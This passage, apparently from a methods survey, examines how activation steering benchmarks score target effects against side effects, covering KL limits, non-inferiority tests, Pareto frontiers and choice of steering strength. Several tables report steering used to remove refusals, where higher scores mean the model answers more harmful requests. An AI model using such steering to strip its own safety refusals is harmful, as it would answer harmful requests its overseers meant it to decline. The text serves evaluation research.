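Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate, but this is weak evidence that it is robust. Under Base64, the target probability fell to between 0.46 and 0.51 in all eight combinations, about what guessing between two answers would give. A method that falls to 0.50 keeps 80% of its target probability only if it started at 0.625 or lower. CAA on Gemma-7B passed because it started at only 0.58. That low starting probability is also why it failed the controllability gate, although steering had raised it by 0.16. Measuring how much of the rise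 over the unsteered model remains after the stress tests would avoid this problem.

### A limit during tuning

Researchers can also apply a limit earlier, when they choose a method's settings. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first ruling out steering strengths at which the output clearly breaks down, then choosing the strength that makes the output express the concept most while keeping the loss of quality under a threshold.

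*SteeringSafety* uses a limit of this kind. It tests each method at a range of layers and, for methods that add a vector, at strengths from −3 to 3. It discards any setting that changes the model too much on ordinary prompts, then chooses the remaining setting with the best validation score on the target.

They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Suppose the unsteered model gives each possible next token x a probability P(x), and the steered model gives it Q(x). Then:

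KL = sum over all tokens of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as the steered model gives less probability to tokens that the unsteered model favours. If the unsteered model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and steering shifts the split to 70:30, the KL divergence is 0.087. At 75:25, it is 0.144. The limit is an average of 0.1, measured on harmless instructions just before the model starts its response.

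The developers compared this standard setup with two others, neither of which has a KL limit. One of them, conditional steering, steers only when the activations on a prompt are similar enough to a reference vector.

Without the limit, steering became more effective at removing refusals and reducing hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Conditional steering removed refusals as effectively as steering without the limit, and its entanglement was close to the standard setup's. It was usually the most effective setup at reducing hallucination and added little entanglement. It did worse on bias because prompts about bias resemble ordinary instructions, so the method often steered when it shouldn't have.

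The effect of the limit varies a great deal between methods. These are the validation scores for removing refusals on Llama-3.1-8B, where a higher score means that the model answers more harmful requests:

| Method | With the KL limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| ACE | 0.645 | 0.645 |
| LAT | 0.012 | 0.578 |
| PCA | 0.066 | 0.524 |
| CAA | 0.042 | 0.042 |

LAT and PCA hardly work under the limit but are fairly effective without it. DIM and ACE usually keep the same settings either way. The limit changed the chosen setting in only 18 of the 75 combinations of model, method and target. One of these is DIM for removing refusals on Gemma-2-2B, which has no ratio in the benchmark because no setting met the limit. Without the limit, its validation score was 0.723.

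Meeting the limit doesn't prevent side effects. The 12.9-point change in social behaviours from removing refusals occurred with the limit in place, as did a 9.7-point change on commonsense morality questions. The KL check covers only the start of responses to harmless instructions, so it can miss changes that appear later in a response or on other kinds of prompt.

### Why a one-point limit is hard to check

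A limit applies to the true loss, but a benchmark can only estimate that loss from a sample of prompts. Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci* that most evaluations report one accuracy per model without testing whether a gap between models could be noise. Two runs of the same model can differ by more than the gap between two models.

Suppose a model gives safe responses to 95% of harmful prompts, and a benchmark runs 1,000 prompts with steering and another 1,000 without. If steering has no effect on safety, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is:

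√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0097

The standard error of the measured loss is about one percentage point, so the benchmark can't reliably check a one-point limit. A harmless method has about a 15% chance of showing a loss of more than one point and failing. A method that truly loses two points has about a 17% chance of showing a loss of one point or less and passing.

Adding metrics makes a harmless method more likely to fail at least one limit. With ten metrics like this one and independent errors, a method that does no damage has only about a 19% chance of passing every limit. Many tests also have fewer than 1,000 prompts. *SteeringSafety* has 858 harmful requests in its test set but only 110 prompts for sycophancy, where the standard error for a score near 0.70 would be about six points.

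### Non-inferiority testing

Non-inferiority testing asks whether the evidence is strong enough to rule out a loss larger than the limit. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the procedure for comparing prediction models. For steering, it would work like this:

1. Choose the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, before seeing the results.
2. Start from the assumption that steering causes a loss at least as large as the margin.
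3. Measure the loss and add 1.645 standard errors, which gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.
4. Pass the method only if this upper bound is below the margin.

If safe responses fall from 95% to 94%, with 1,000 prompts in each run, the measured loss is 1 point and the upper bound on the true loss is about 2.7 points. The method therefore passes with a three-point margin but fails with a two-point one. With a one-point margin, even a method with no measured loss would fail, because its upper bound would be 1.6 points.

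A non-inferiority test differs from an ordinary significance test, which starts by assuming no difference. Goyal and Daumé measured a loss of 0.07 in MMLU accuracy that was not statistically significant, but it would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.05 because it exceeds that margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none came with a numerical margin stated in advance.

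Singh also gives a formula for the number of test items needed:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / m)²

Here m is the margin and s depends on the design. If the two runs use separate samples, s = √(2p(1 − p)), where p is the baseline score. If both use the same items, s = √d, where d is the share of items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The result gives a truly harmless method an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test. (Singh uses the formula for a test that rules out gains as well as losses, which would need nearly 40% more items for the same chance.)

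For the 95% safe-response rate, the formula gives:

| Margin | Prompts per run, separate samples | Prompts per run, same prompts and 4% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,874 | 2,474 |
| 2 points | 1,469 | 619 |
| 3 points | 653 | 275 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts. Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number needed if the models usually agree. Singh found that compressed models typically disagreed with the originals on 14% of MMLU questions, so a two-point margin needs 2,164 questions instead of the 7,727 that separate samples would require. Steering may change more answers than compression does, which would increase the number of questions needed.

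A failed test can mean that the method does harm or that the benchmark is too small. *Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of AI agents, set a margin of 0.10 in advance, and four of six versions of its system failed only because the confidence interval was wider than the margin. The study treats these failures as a lack of evidence and estimates that it would need 10 to 100 times as many tasks. Its 90 pairs of runs covered only 15 tasks, so it counted only the tasks as independent evidence. Steering benchmarks that reuse the same questions for many concepts have the same problem.

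If a method must pass a test for every limit, the individual tests don't need a stricter significance level. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses this approach, called an intersection–union test. With each test at the 5% level, a method that breaches one limit has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But harmless methods are more likely to fail as limits are added. A method with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has about an 11% chance of passing all ten, so a benchmark with many limits needs much larger samples to pass harmless methods reliably.

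### Choosing the limit

Most published limits are arguably arbitrary. Ding and colleagues chose theirs by inspecting score distributions. The KL limit of 0.1 comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and later work reused it, including *COSMIC* (2025) and *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). This reuse makes studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show that 0.1 is the right limit. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* acknowledges that nobody has externally validated its tolerance of 0.02.

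It also matters when the margin is set, because anyone who has seen the results can pick a margin that gives the desired verdict. *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that use software tools, tested a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the results were in. All five comparisons fell inside it, and the paper rightly labels the test exploratory.

A penalty weight is no less arbitrary, though, and a limit is easier to connect to consequences. If an assistant receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, a one-point loss of safety means about 100 more unsafe answers a day, and a safety team can decide whether that is acceptable. Researchers can also compare the limit with a known difference between models. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026), which compares compressed coding models, uses a margin of 3 points, partly because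 moving from a 3-billion to a 7-billion-parameter model gained at least 5.2 points.

Small changes near a limit can also reverse a ranking. Medium loses exactly 0.10 on each metric, so it wins with a limit of 0.10 but would be disqualified by one more wrong answer. In Ding and colleagues' results, CAA on Gemma-7B raised the target probability on hallucination questions from 0.66 to 0.80, missing the required rise by 0.01.

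Researchers can show how much the choice of limit matters by reporting the range of limits over which a verdict holds. For the compressed coding models, every verdict in the main comparison held for margins between 2.6 and 3.1 points. That range is narrow, and a team that wanted a two-point margin would need a new analysis. The significance level is also a cutoff. After correction for testing several model sizes, two of the p-values were 0.051, just above the usual 0.05.

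### Tuning to just inside the limit

A hard limit gives developers no reason to reduce damage below the limit. A developer who can adjust steering strength will usually increase it until the damage reaches the limit, because the extra target effect improves the ranking and the extra damage doesn't lower it. With a limit of 0.12, the developer of Mild would benefit from making it more like Medium.

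Noise helps such a developer. Suppose the limit is a one-point loss of safety, and five versions of a method each truly lose two points. With 1,000 prompts in each run, each version has about a 17% chance of passing, so there is about a 61% chance that at least one will. If the developer then reports only that version, the benchmark will record a loss within the limit.

Testing the chosen version on fresh prompts removes most of this advantage, and a non-inferiority test makes a lucky pass much less likely. A benchmark can also discourage damage below the limit by applying a penalty weight to the methods that pass. With a limit of 0.12 and a weight of 5, Mild scores 0.40 and Medium 0.20, so Mild wins. This rule needs both a limit and a weight, but the weight no longer has to prevent severe damage by itself.

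### Limits on the wrong test

A limit on one metric does not prevent losses on others. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat up to a steering strength of 2, but by then the perplexity of Qwen-7B, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen by 30%. A limit on MMLU accuracy alone would have allowed a strength of 2. At a strength of 8, perplexity had risen by 395% and MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.318.

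MMLU can be sensitive to collateral damage, and it was the most sensitive of three capability tests in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty with a method called StTP lowered its MMLU score by about 16 points, but steering it towards compassion lowered the score by only 4. StTP corrects tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary. In this model, many neutral tokens fell on the wrong side of the honesty boundary, so the method interfered with harmless text. Under a five-point limit, StTP would pass for compassion and fail for honesty.

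Safety limits have the same weakness, since a limit measured on ordinary harmful requests misses losses that appear only under adversarial prompts. *How Far Can You Steer?* also found that settings within its limits could still damage capabilities those limits didn't cover.

A benchmark could fix this by limiting more metrics, but each new limit requires more testing and makes a harmless method more likely to fail. Ong and colleagues' forecasting method ranks the likely side effects of steering before anyone steers the model, and predicts whether each behaviour will become stronger or weaker. A benchmark could use the forecast to decide which behaviours need a limit and a large test set, but it would still need to test some low-ranked behaviours in case the forecast is wrong.

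## Pareto frontiers, which rank only some pairs of methods

A penalty weight and a hard limit both require someone to decide how much damage matters, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A Pareto frontier avoids the decision by ranking one method above another only when the first does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

### When one method dominates another

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give the definition in symbols. For two methods with scores a and b, where higher is better:

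a dominates b if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every measure i, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one

The Pareto frontier is the set of methods that no other method dominates. To find it, a researcher compares every pair of methods and removes any method that another dominates.

Among the four invented methods, gain rises from 0.05 for Weak to 0.88 for Strong, and damage rises in the same order, from 0.001 to 0.18. None of them therefore dominates another, and all four are on the frontier. The unsteered model is also on the frontier because it has no damage.

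The frontier does rule out worse methods. Suppose a fifth method, Clumsy, has a gain of 0.45 and damage of 0.05. Mild has more gain (0.50) and less damage (0.02), so it dominates Clumsy, which is therefore not on the frontier.

When two methods tie on a measure, whether one dominates the other can depend on the definition of dominance. On target behaviour and accuracy alone, Weak scores 0.15 and 0.80, and the unsteered model scores 0.10 and 0.80. Weak dominates under the usual definition because it is better on one measure and equal on the other. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, require the dominant method to be better on every measure, which would keep the unsteered model on the frontier. They argue that a user who cares only about the tied measure has no performance reason to discard either option, and might choose by cost or availability.

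### What a frontier settles

A dominated method is a poor choice whatever the user's priorities. Someone who cares only about gain, only about damage, or about any weighted mix of the two would choose Mild over Clumsy. The harmonic mean also ranks a method above any method it dominates, provided all the scores are positive. Under a hard limit, a dominated method can at best tie with the method that dominates it.

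When methods make the target behaviour worse, the benefit-to-damage ratio can rank a dominated method above the one that dominates it, because dividing a negative benefit by more damage gives a higher score. Checking for dominance before computing ratios would catch this error.

Dominance can also rule out settings of a single method. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a software toolkit, includes a test of PASTA, a method that makes a model pay more attention to chosen parts of its prompt, such as an instruction. The test measures instruction following and response quality on a small Qwen model. Both get worse at strengths above roughly 10 to 15, so those settings are dominated on these two measures.

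Users have to choose among the methods on the frontier. Medium is better than Mild for a user who thinks 0.20 of extra gain is worth 0.08 of extra damage. The choice may also depend on factors that the benchmark didn't measure. For example, activation steering needs access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a model through an online service might have to use a dominated prompt.

Some papers use "frontier" differently. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses it to mean the best setting within a hard limit, not a comparison based on dominance.

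### Why extra measures weaken the comparison

A method is off the Pareto frontier only if another method matches or beats it on every measure. Adding a measure can therefore bring methods onto the frontier, but it never removes one unless that method was tied with another on all the earlier measures.

Random scores show how quickly this happens. Suppose a benchmark gives 23 methods, the number that Yang and colleagues tested, independent random scores on two measures. Sort the methods from best to worst on the first measure. The second method in the list is undominated only if it beats the first on the other measure, which has a probability of 1/2. The third must beat both methods above it, with a probability of 1/3, and so on down the list. The expected number of undominated methods is:

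1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/23 ≈ 3.7

The same argument works for more measures. Let E(k, n) be the expected number of undominated methods among n methods on k measures. The formula that Jacobovic and Zuk give is equivalent to:

E(k, n) = E(k − 1, 1)/1 + E(k − 1, 2)/2 + … + E(k − 1, n)/n

with E(1, n) = 1, because only the best method is undominated on a single measure. For 23 methods, this gives:

| Number of measures | Expected number of undominated methods |
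|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 18.5 |
| 8 | 21.5 |
| 12 | 22.9 |

If 23 methods had random, independent scores on twelve measures, a given method would beat another on all twelve with probability 1/2¹², or 1 in 4,096. There are 506 ways to choose a winner and a loser from 23 methods, so a table of these scores would contain an average of 506/4,096, or about 0.12, pairs in which one method dominates the other. Most such tables would rule out no methods.

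Testing more methods helps only a little. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that, for large numbers of methods, about one dominated method remains when the number of measures reaches roughly 2.9 times the natural logarithm of the number of methods. That is about nine measures for 23 methods and 13 for 100. Doubling the number of methods quadruples the number of pairs, but adding two measures makes dominance four times as rare.

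Real scores are correlated, so these figures only illustrate the problem. A model that writes good code is often good at mathematics too, which makes dominance much more common. Shan and colleagues used three public datasets in which people compared answers from pairs of language models, and scored each model on each kind of task by its average win rate against the others. The last column of the table gives the number of undominated models to expect on average if scores were random and independent.

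| Dataset | Models | Measures | Undominated models | With random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 35 | 5 | 3 | 21.5 |
| SearchArena | 8 | 9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| VisionArena | 12 | 8 | 3 | 11.6 |

These datasets compare whole models, and steering methods may behave differently. Different kinds of damage often rise together, which makes the frontier smaller, but damage also rises with target effect, which makes it larger. If a larger target effect always comes with more damage, every method is on the frontier even with only two measures, as the four invented methods are.

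Sampling error also affects the frontier, because a tiny lead on one measure can keep a method from being dominated. Shan and colleagues designed a procedure that keeps collecting comparisons until it can identify the whole frontier with at most a 5% chance of error. It stops testing a model once it is clear whether that model is on the frontier. On the three datasets, a version that kept testing every model needed about 4 to 17 times as many comparisons.

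### Prompt steering on SteerScope's frontier

Combining several measures first can keep a frontier useful. SteerScope, by Yang and colleagues, plots each method's concept expression against its composite damage, the equally weighted average of eleven normalized losses. A method with adjustable strength appears as a curve, with one point for each strength. Prompt steering has no strength setting, so it appears as a single point.

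Combining the losses shrinks the frontier without adding any methods. If one method dominates another on all twelve measures, it also has at least as much concept expression and no more composite damage. The reverse doesn't hold, because a low average can include a large loss on one metric. Which methods remain therefore depends on the weights in the average.

Yang and colleagues found that, on both of the Gemma models they tested, every activation steering method that expressed the concept more than prompt steering did, at any strength, also caused more composite damage. A-PSR, for example, had concept gains of 1.20 and 1.30 points and composite damage of 0.11 and 0.12.

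A-PSR is an interesting comparison because Heyman and Vandeputte designed it to imitate prompting (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026). They compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt and found that the prompt changes activations much more at some tokens than at others. Most activation steering methods steer every token equally strongly, but A-PSR learns from examples of prompted answers how strongly to steer each token.

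Activation steering therefore doesn't dominate prompt steering, but this doesn't make prompt steering better than A-PSR. Yang and colleagues also graded both methods on 50 text concepts with English instructions, using each method's best overall strength. The fifth column of this table is the concept gain minus both losses, so each loss has a penalty weight of 1. The last column is the gain in the harmonic mean of the three grades, as in AxBench.

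| Model and method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Gain minus losses | Harmonic-mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, prompt steering | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.832 | 0.844 |
| 2B, A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| 9B, prompt steering | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 | 1.004 | 1.028 |
| 9B, A-PSR | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 | 1.108 | 1.180 |

A-PSR has the larger gain and the larger losses on both models, so neither method dominates the other. With penalty weights of 1, prompt steering scores higher on the 2B model and A-PSR scores higher on the 9B model, while A-PSR scores higher on both under the harmonic mean. Adding the other nine damage metrics could change these results. But someone who needs the concept to appear as strongly as possible could reasonably choose A-PSR, because it can reach levels of concept expression that prompt steering did not.

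### A million random weightings

Equal weights on the eleven damage metrics are hard to justify, so Yang and colleagues tested whether prompt steering's position depended on them. They drew a million random sets of weights, each summing to 1, and recomputed every method's composite damage at every strength. For each set, they counted prompt steering as undominated if no other method, at any strength, had both more concept expression and less composite damage.

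They repeated this with three kinds of random weights. Nearly even weights stay close to 1/11 each. Uniform weights are drawn so that every possible combination is equally likely. Sparse weights put most of the total on a few metrics, which matches a user who cares about only one or two kinds of damage.

| Kind of weights | Undominated on the 2B model | Undominated on the 9B model |
|---|---|---|
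| Nearly even | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Uniform | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Sparse | 88.61% | 92.07% |

This is good evidence that the result is not due to equal weights. It also means that no rival beat prompt steering on all twelve measures at once, because such a rival would have dominated it in every draw. However, some users may have a better option, since with sparse weights at least one rival dominated prompt steering in about one draw in nine on the 2B model and one in thirteen on the 9B model.

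The test does not show how often prompt steering is the best choice, because it randomizes only the weights on different kinds of damage. The choice between prompt steering and A-PSR depends on how damage is weighed against target effect, which the test does not randomize.

Some poor methods also easily pass the test of being undominated. Suppose a researcher runs the same test on the four invented methods, with uniform random weights on accuracy and safety. Weak and Strong are undominated in 100% of draws, Weak because it always has the least damage and Strong because it has the most gain. Weak passes even though it hardly steers the model. Mild and Medium are undominated in about 97% and 74% of draws, because Strong dominates Mild when nearly all the weight is on accuracy and Medium when most of it is.

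The percentages also treat the measured scores as exact. Yang and colleagues report confidence intervals for the percentages, but these cover only the randomness of the weights, not judge errors or the limited set of concepts tested.

### Choosing the axes

AxBench uses different measures for its frontier. It plots each steering method's concept grade at a range of strengths against its instruction grade, which measures relevance to the user's request. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept grade at every level of the instruction grade, so it formed the whole frontier. The plot leaves out fluency, the third AxBench grade, as well as knowledge, bias and refusals.

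ReFT-r1 did much worse in Yang and colleagues' later test on 50 text concepts. A-PSR dominated it on all three grades on the 9B model, and prompt steering did so on the 2B model. One reason is that the later test included stronger methods, including A-PSR, which did not exist when Wu and colleagues made their plot. A method's place on a frontier depends on the other methods in the benchmark as well as on the measures.

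The same test on the 9B model shows how much the measures matter. It compares each method at one strength and includes a control that steers in a direction computed from randomly shuffled examples.

| Grades compared | Methods on the frontier, apart from the control |
|---|---|
| Concept, relevance and fluency | Simple prompt steering, A-PSR, HyperSteer, prompt steering, AUSteer |
| Concept and relevance | Simple prompt steering, A-PSR, prompt steering, AUSteer |
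| Concept and fluency | Simple prompt steering |

Simple prompt steering, which uses a fixed sentence to tell the model to include the concept even where it makes no sense, had the highest concept gain (1.453) and slightly better fluency than the unsteered model. On those two grades, it dominates everything else in the test, including no steering. But its relevance fell by 0.514, about a quarter of the scale, so leaving relevance out of a benchmark would favor a method whose answers are much less relevant to the user's request.

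HyperSteer is on the frontier only when fluency counts, because it lost 0.092 on fluency while A-PSR lost 0.104. A-PSR was clearly better on the other two grades. The 0.012 difference in fluency, on a two-point scale, could easily be noise. If the benchmark treated differences that small as ties, A-PSR would dominate HyperSteer.

AUSteer is on the frontier only because it caused almost no damage. It lowered the concept grade by 0.009, so it did not steer the model at this strength. The random control is also on the frontier in the first two rows, with a concept gain of just 0.034. A benchmark could keep such methods off the frontier by requiring a minimum target effect.

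### Frontier methods that no penalty weight selects

A user who knows their priorities still has to pick one method from the frontier, and a penalty weight seems a natural way to choose. If every weight is positive, the method with the highest weighted score is always on the frontier (*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, 2026), but some methods on the frontier don't have the highest score at any weight.

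Medium is one of them if its gain is 0.68 instead of 0.70. It stays on the frontier, because Mild has less gain and Strong has more damage, but it loses at every weight:

| Weight | Mild | Medium, with a gain of 0.68 | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.580 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 2.375 | 0.453 | 0.443 | 0.453 |
| 3 | 0.440 | 0.380 | 0.340 |

A short proof covers the weights that the table leaves out. Mild scores 0.50 − 0.02*w* and Strong scores 0.88 − 0.18*w*, so the average of their scores is:

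0.69 − 0.10*w*

Medium scores 0.68 − 0.10*w*, which is 0.01 below the average of Mild and Strong at every weight. The better of those two scores at least their average, so Medium never scores highest.

A graph with damage on the horizontal axis and gain on the vertical axis shows the same thing. A rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose an area called the convex hull. The straight line from Mild to Strong passes through a gain of 0.69 at a damage of 0.10, so Medium, at 0.68, lies just inside the hull. For any penalty weight *w*, methods with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope *w*, and a higher line means a higher score. The highest line that touches any method meets the hull only at its edge, so it can't pass through Medium.

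*ParetoChat* (2026) calls a frontier point supported if some set of weights selects it and unsupported if none does. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) explains that this distinction applies to any number of measures. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, describes the extreme case, in which the whole frontier between its two ends lies below the straight line joining them, so weighted scores select only the ends.

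Averaging the off-target metrics can make a method unsupported. Medium loses 0.10 on both accuracy and safety, while Strong loses 0.01 on accuracy and 0.35 on safety. With separate weights of 0.5 on accuracy and 1.5 on safety, the version of Medium with a gain of 0.68 scores 0.48, ahead of Mild at 0.46 and Strong at 0.35. That version was unsupported only because averaging hid its lead over Strong on safety.

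An unsupported method such as Medium can be worth choosing even when a mixture of other methods does slightly better on average. A company could send half its requests to a model steered with Mild and half to one steered with Strong. The average gain would be 0.69 and the average damage 0.10, compared with Medium's gain of 0.68 at the same damage. But this mixture loses 0.185 on safety, nearly twice as much as Medium, and users would get quite different behaviour depending on which model answered. A team that cares most about safety would have good reason to prefer Medium.

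Other rules can select unsupported methods. With a limit of 0.10 on each loss, Medium wins because Strong fails the safety limit and Mild has less gain. Medium also has the highest harmonic mean, 0.772 against 0.759 for Strong and 0.746 for Mild. With a single penalty weight on average damage, the choice switches directly from Strong to Mild as the weight passes 2.375, and the selected method's gain drops from 0.88 to 0.50.

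## Scoring one steering strength or the whole trade-off curve

Each of the four invented methods has one gain score and one damage score. A real activation steering method has a pair of scores for every steering strength, and these pairs form a trade-off curve. To rank such methods, a benchmark has to either pick one strength for each method, called the operating point, or reduce each curve to a single number.

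The steering strength at which a method is scored can matter as much as the scoring rule. Suppose Weak, Mild, Medium and Strong are four strengths of a single method. A developer who picks the strength with the highest harmonic mean gets Medium, with damage of 0.10. Picking the largest target effect gives Strong, with damage of 0.18, and using a penalty weight of 5 gives Mild, with damage of 0.02. If the benchmark then applies a hard limit of 0.05 to each loss, the method passes only at Mild.

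Three of the benchmarks discussed so far pick the operating point in different ways:

| Benchmark | Strengths tried | Separate strength for each | Score maximized | Data for the final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 14 | Concept | Harmonic mean of three grades | Five other instructions |
| SteerScope | 14 for most methods | Model | Average harmonic mean | The same prompts |
| FaithSteer-BENCH | 9 or 14 | Model | Probability of the target answer | Separate test questions |

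### Tuning the strength for each concept

For each AxBench concept, Wu and colleagues draw ten general instructions and have the steered model answer them at each of 14 strengths. They use five of the instructions to find the strength with the best harmonic mean and the other five to score the method at that strength.

It matters to choose the steering strength and score it on separate instructions, because the highest of 14 noisy averages usually overstates the true score. Suppose a steered model succeeds on one response in five at every strength, and each success scores 1.5 while each failure scores 0. The true score is then 0.30 at all 14 strengths. With only five responses per strength, the highest of the 14 averages is about 0.79 on average, more than double the true score. Scoring the chosen strength on five new instructions gives 0.30 on average.

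Even with fresh instructions, a strength chosen from only five responses will often not be the best one, and the final score will then understate what the method can do. This most hurts methods that work only in a narrow range of strengths, which may be fair because they are also harder to tune in practice.

Tuning the strength for each concept also hides how much the best strength varies between concepts. Suppose a method scores 1.2 on one concept and 0.2 on another at a low strength, and 0.3 and 1.2 at a high strength. Its average is 1.2 if each concept gets its own strength, but 0.75 at best if both use the same one. AxBench reports something like the 1.2 average, which suits a developer who will tune every concept with an LLM judge. Someone who wants to set the strength once should expect a result closer to 0.75.

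Wu and colleagues state that they selected the strength independently for every concept in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) write in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench applies one strength to all features. Jørgensen and Hansen choose a separate strength for each feature of a sparse autoencoder because features probably need different ones, so both studies select strengths individually.

Jørgensen and Hansen tune the strength for each feature, as AxBench does, but with more data. They try 20 strengths on 20 instructions, choosing the strength on 15 of the instructions and scoring it on the other five. They rotate the groups until every instruction has been used for scoring, then repeat the whole procedure ten times with new groups. On AxBench, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but remained behind prompting. Tuning by feature can't explain the improvement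 over AxBench's original results, since AxBench already did it. A more likely cause is their new way of choosing and labelling features, perhaps helped by having three times as many instructions for tuning.

### One strength for all concepts

In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues choose a single strength for each method on each model, the one with the best average harmonic mean over all concepts. They choose it on the same prompts they score, which they acknowledge may make the result somewhat optimistic.

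The optimism is probably small. Most methods have 5,000 graded responses at each strength, from 500 concepts with ten instructions each. For the method that succeeds one time in five, the best of 14 such averages would be about 0.31 instead of 0.30. The actual best-of-14 average would be a little higher, because responses about the same concept tend to succeed or fail together.

More importantly, this harmonic mean leaves out accuracy and safety, so the chosen strength can be too high for either. A-PSR may be an example. *Steer Like the LLM* trains it so that a strength of 1 corresponds to a response that fully shows the target behaviour, but Yang and colleagues selected a strength of 2 on the 2B model. This may partly explain why A-PSR expressed the concept more than prompt steering did and also lost more relevance.

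A strength that suits one set of prompts can also be wrong for another. Yang and colleagues kept the chosen strengths fixed when they moved from English instructions to the four other languages. These are some of the results on the 2B model, where FLAS is a method that uses a second network to produce the intervention:

| Method | Strength | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
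|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | none | 0.957 | 1.029 | 0.111 | 0.197 |
| A-PSR | 2.0 | 1.312 | 1.339 | 0.484 | 0.585 |
| Difference in means | 0.8 | 0.314 | 0.309 | 0.265 | 0.606 |
| FLAS | 2.5 | 1.061 | 0.465 | 0.671 | 0.572 |

Difference in means raised the concept score as much in the other languages as in English, but it lowered relevance more than twice as much. FLAS lost more than half of its gain in the other languages. The test can't show whether these methods transfer badly at every strength or only at the strength that worked best in English.

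Yang and colleagues avoid most of these problems in their main comparison, which plots a full curve for each method up to the strength that produces the most concept expression. They repeated their test of random damage weights with only one strength per method. Under uniform weights, the share of draws in which prompt steering was undominated rose from 99.83% to 99.999% on the 2B model and stayed at 99.92% on the 9B model. Their conclusion about prompt steering therefore doesn't depend on how they picked the operating points.

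### Maximizing the target effect alone

Ding and colleagues argue that a company would not retune a steering method every time its prompts change, so FaithSteer-BENCH sets the strength once, on held-out calibration data, and keeps it fixed for every later test. For each candidate strength, they measure the average probability of the target answer on each of several datasets and take a fixed quantile of those averages. They choose the strength with the highest result. If several strengths nearly tie, they prefer one whose neighbours also do well, to avoid choosing an isolated spike.

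This rule ignores damage completely. It would choose Strong from the four invented settings, and the benchmark's test of general accuracy would then judge the method at its most harmful setting. (An appendix to the paper describes the search as balancing steering strength against coherence, which doesn't match the formula in the main text.)

The chosen strength was 1 for CAA on every model. For the other three methods it was 20, except on Gemma-7B, where it was 2. These numbers aren't comparable between methods because the methods' vectors differ in length. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over the four general tests and eight target behaviours, PCA lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy, ITI lost about 5, and CAA lost none. The benchmark's limit is 2 points. PCA or ITI might have passed at a lower strength with a smaller target effect, but testing only one strength can't show this.

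The rule is more favorable to the methods on target effect because it searches for the strength with the highest target probability. The many failures on that test are therefore unlikely to come from choosing strengths that were too weak.

Using one strength for eight behaviours can still hurt individual ones. At a strength of 20, PCA lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's target probability on hallucination questions from 0.59 to 0.36. The candidate strengths included 0, which would have left it at 0.59. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed operating point doesn't capture the full trade-off across strengths.

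### Prompts have no strength to tune

AxBench chooses among 14 settings per concept for each activation steering method, but uses only one for prompting. It scores a single response to each of the five test instructions for prompting and for fine-tuned models. Prompting still had the highest average score of the methods tested, so the selection procedure can't be the reason it won. Its lead might be larger if AxBench also chose among several prompts.

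SteerScope's frontier favours activation steering in the same way, since a method with 14 strengths has 14 chances to dominate prompt steering, although none of the strengths did so under equal weights.

Benchmark designers could treat the methods more equally by writing several prompts for each concept, from a gentle suggestion to a strict order, and using the tuning instructions to choose among them. The prompts' results would form a rough trade-off curve, as with the short and long persona prompts that Hu and colleagues tested. Testing a fine-tuned model at several stages of training could also produce a curve.

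### Comparing methods at equal damage

Another option is to compare target effects at a fixed level of damage. *Steer Like the LLM* does this for three personality traits, evil, sycophancy and hallucination. An LLM judge scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Heyman and Vandeputte report how strongly each method's responses express the trait when their average coherence is 80, and when it matches that of prompt steering.

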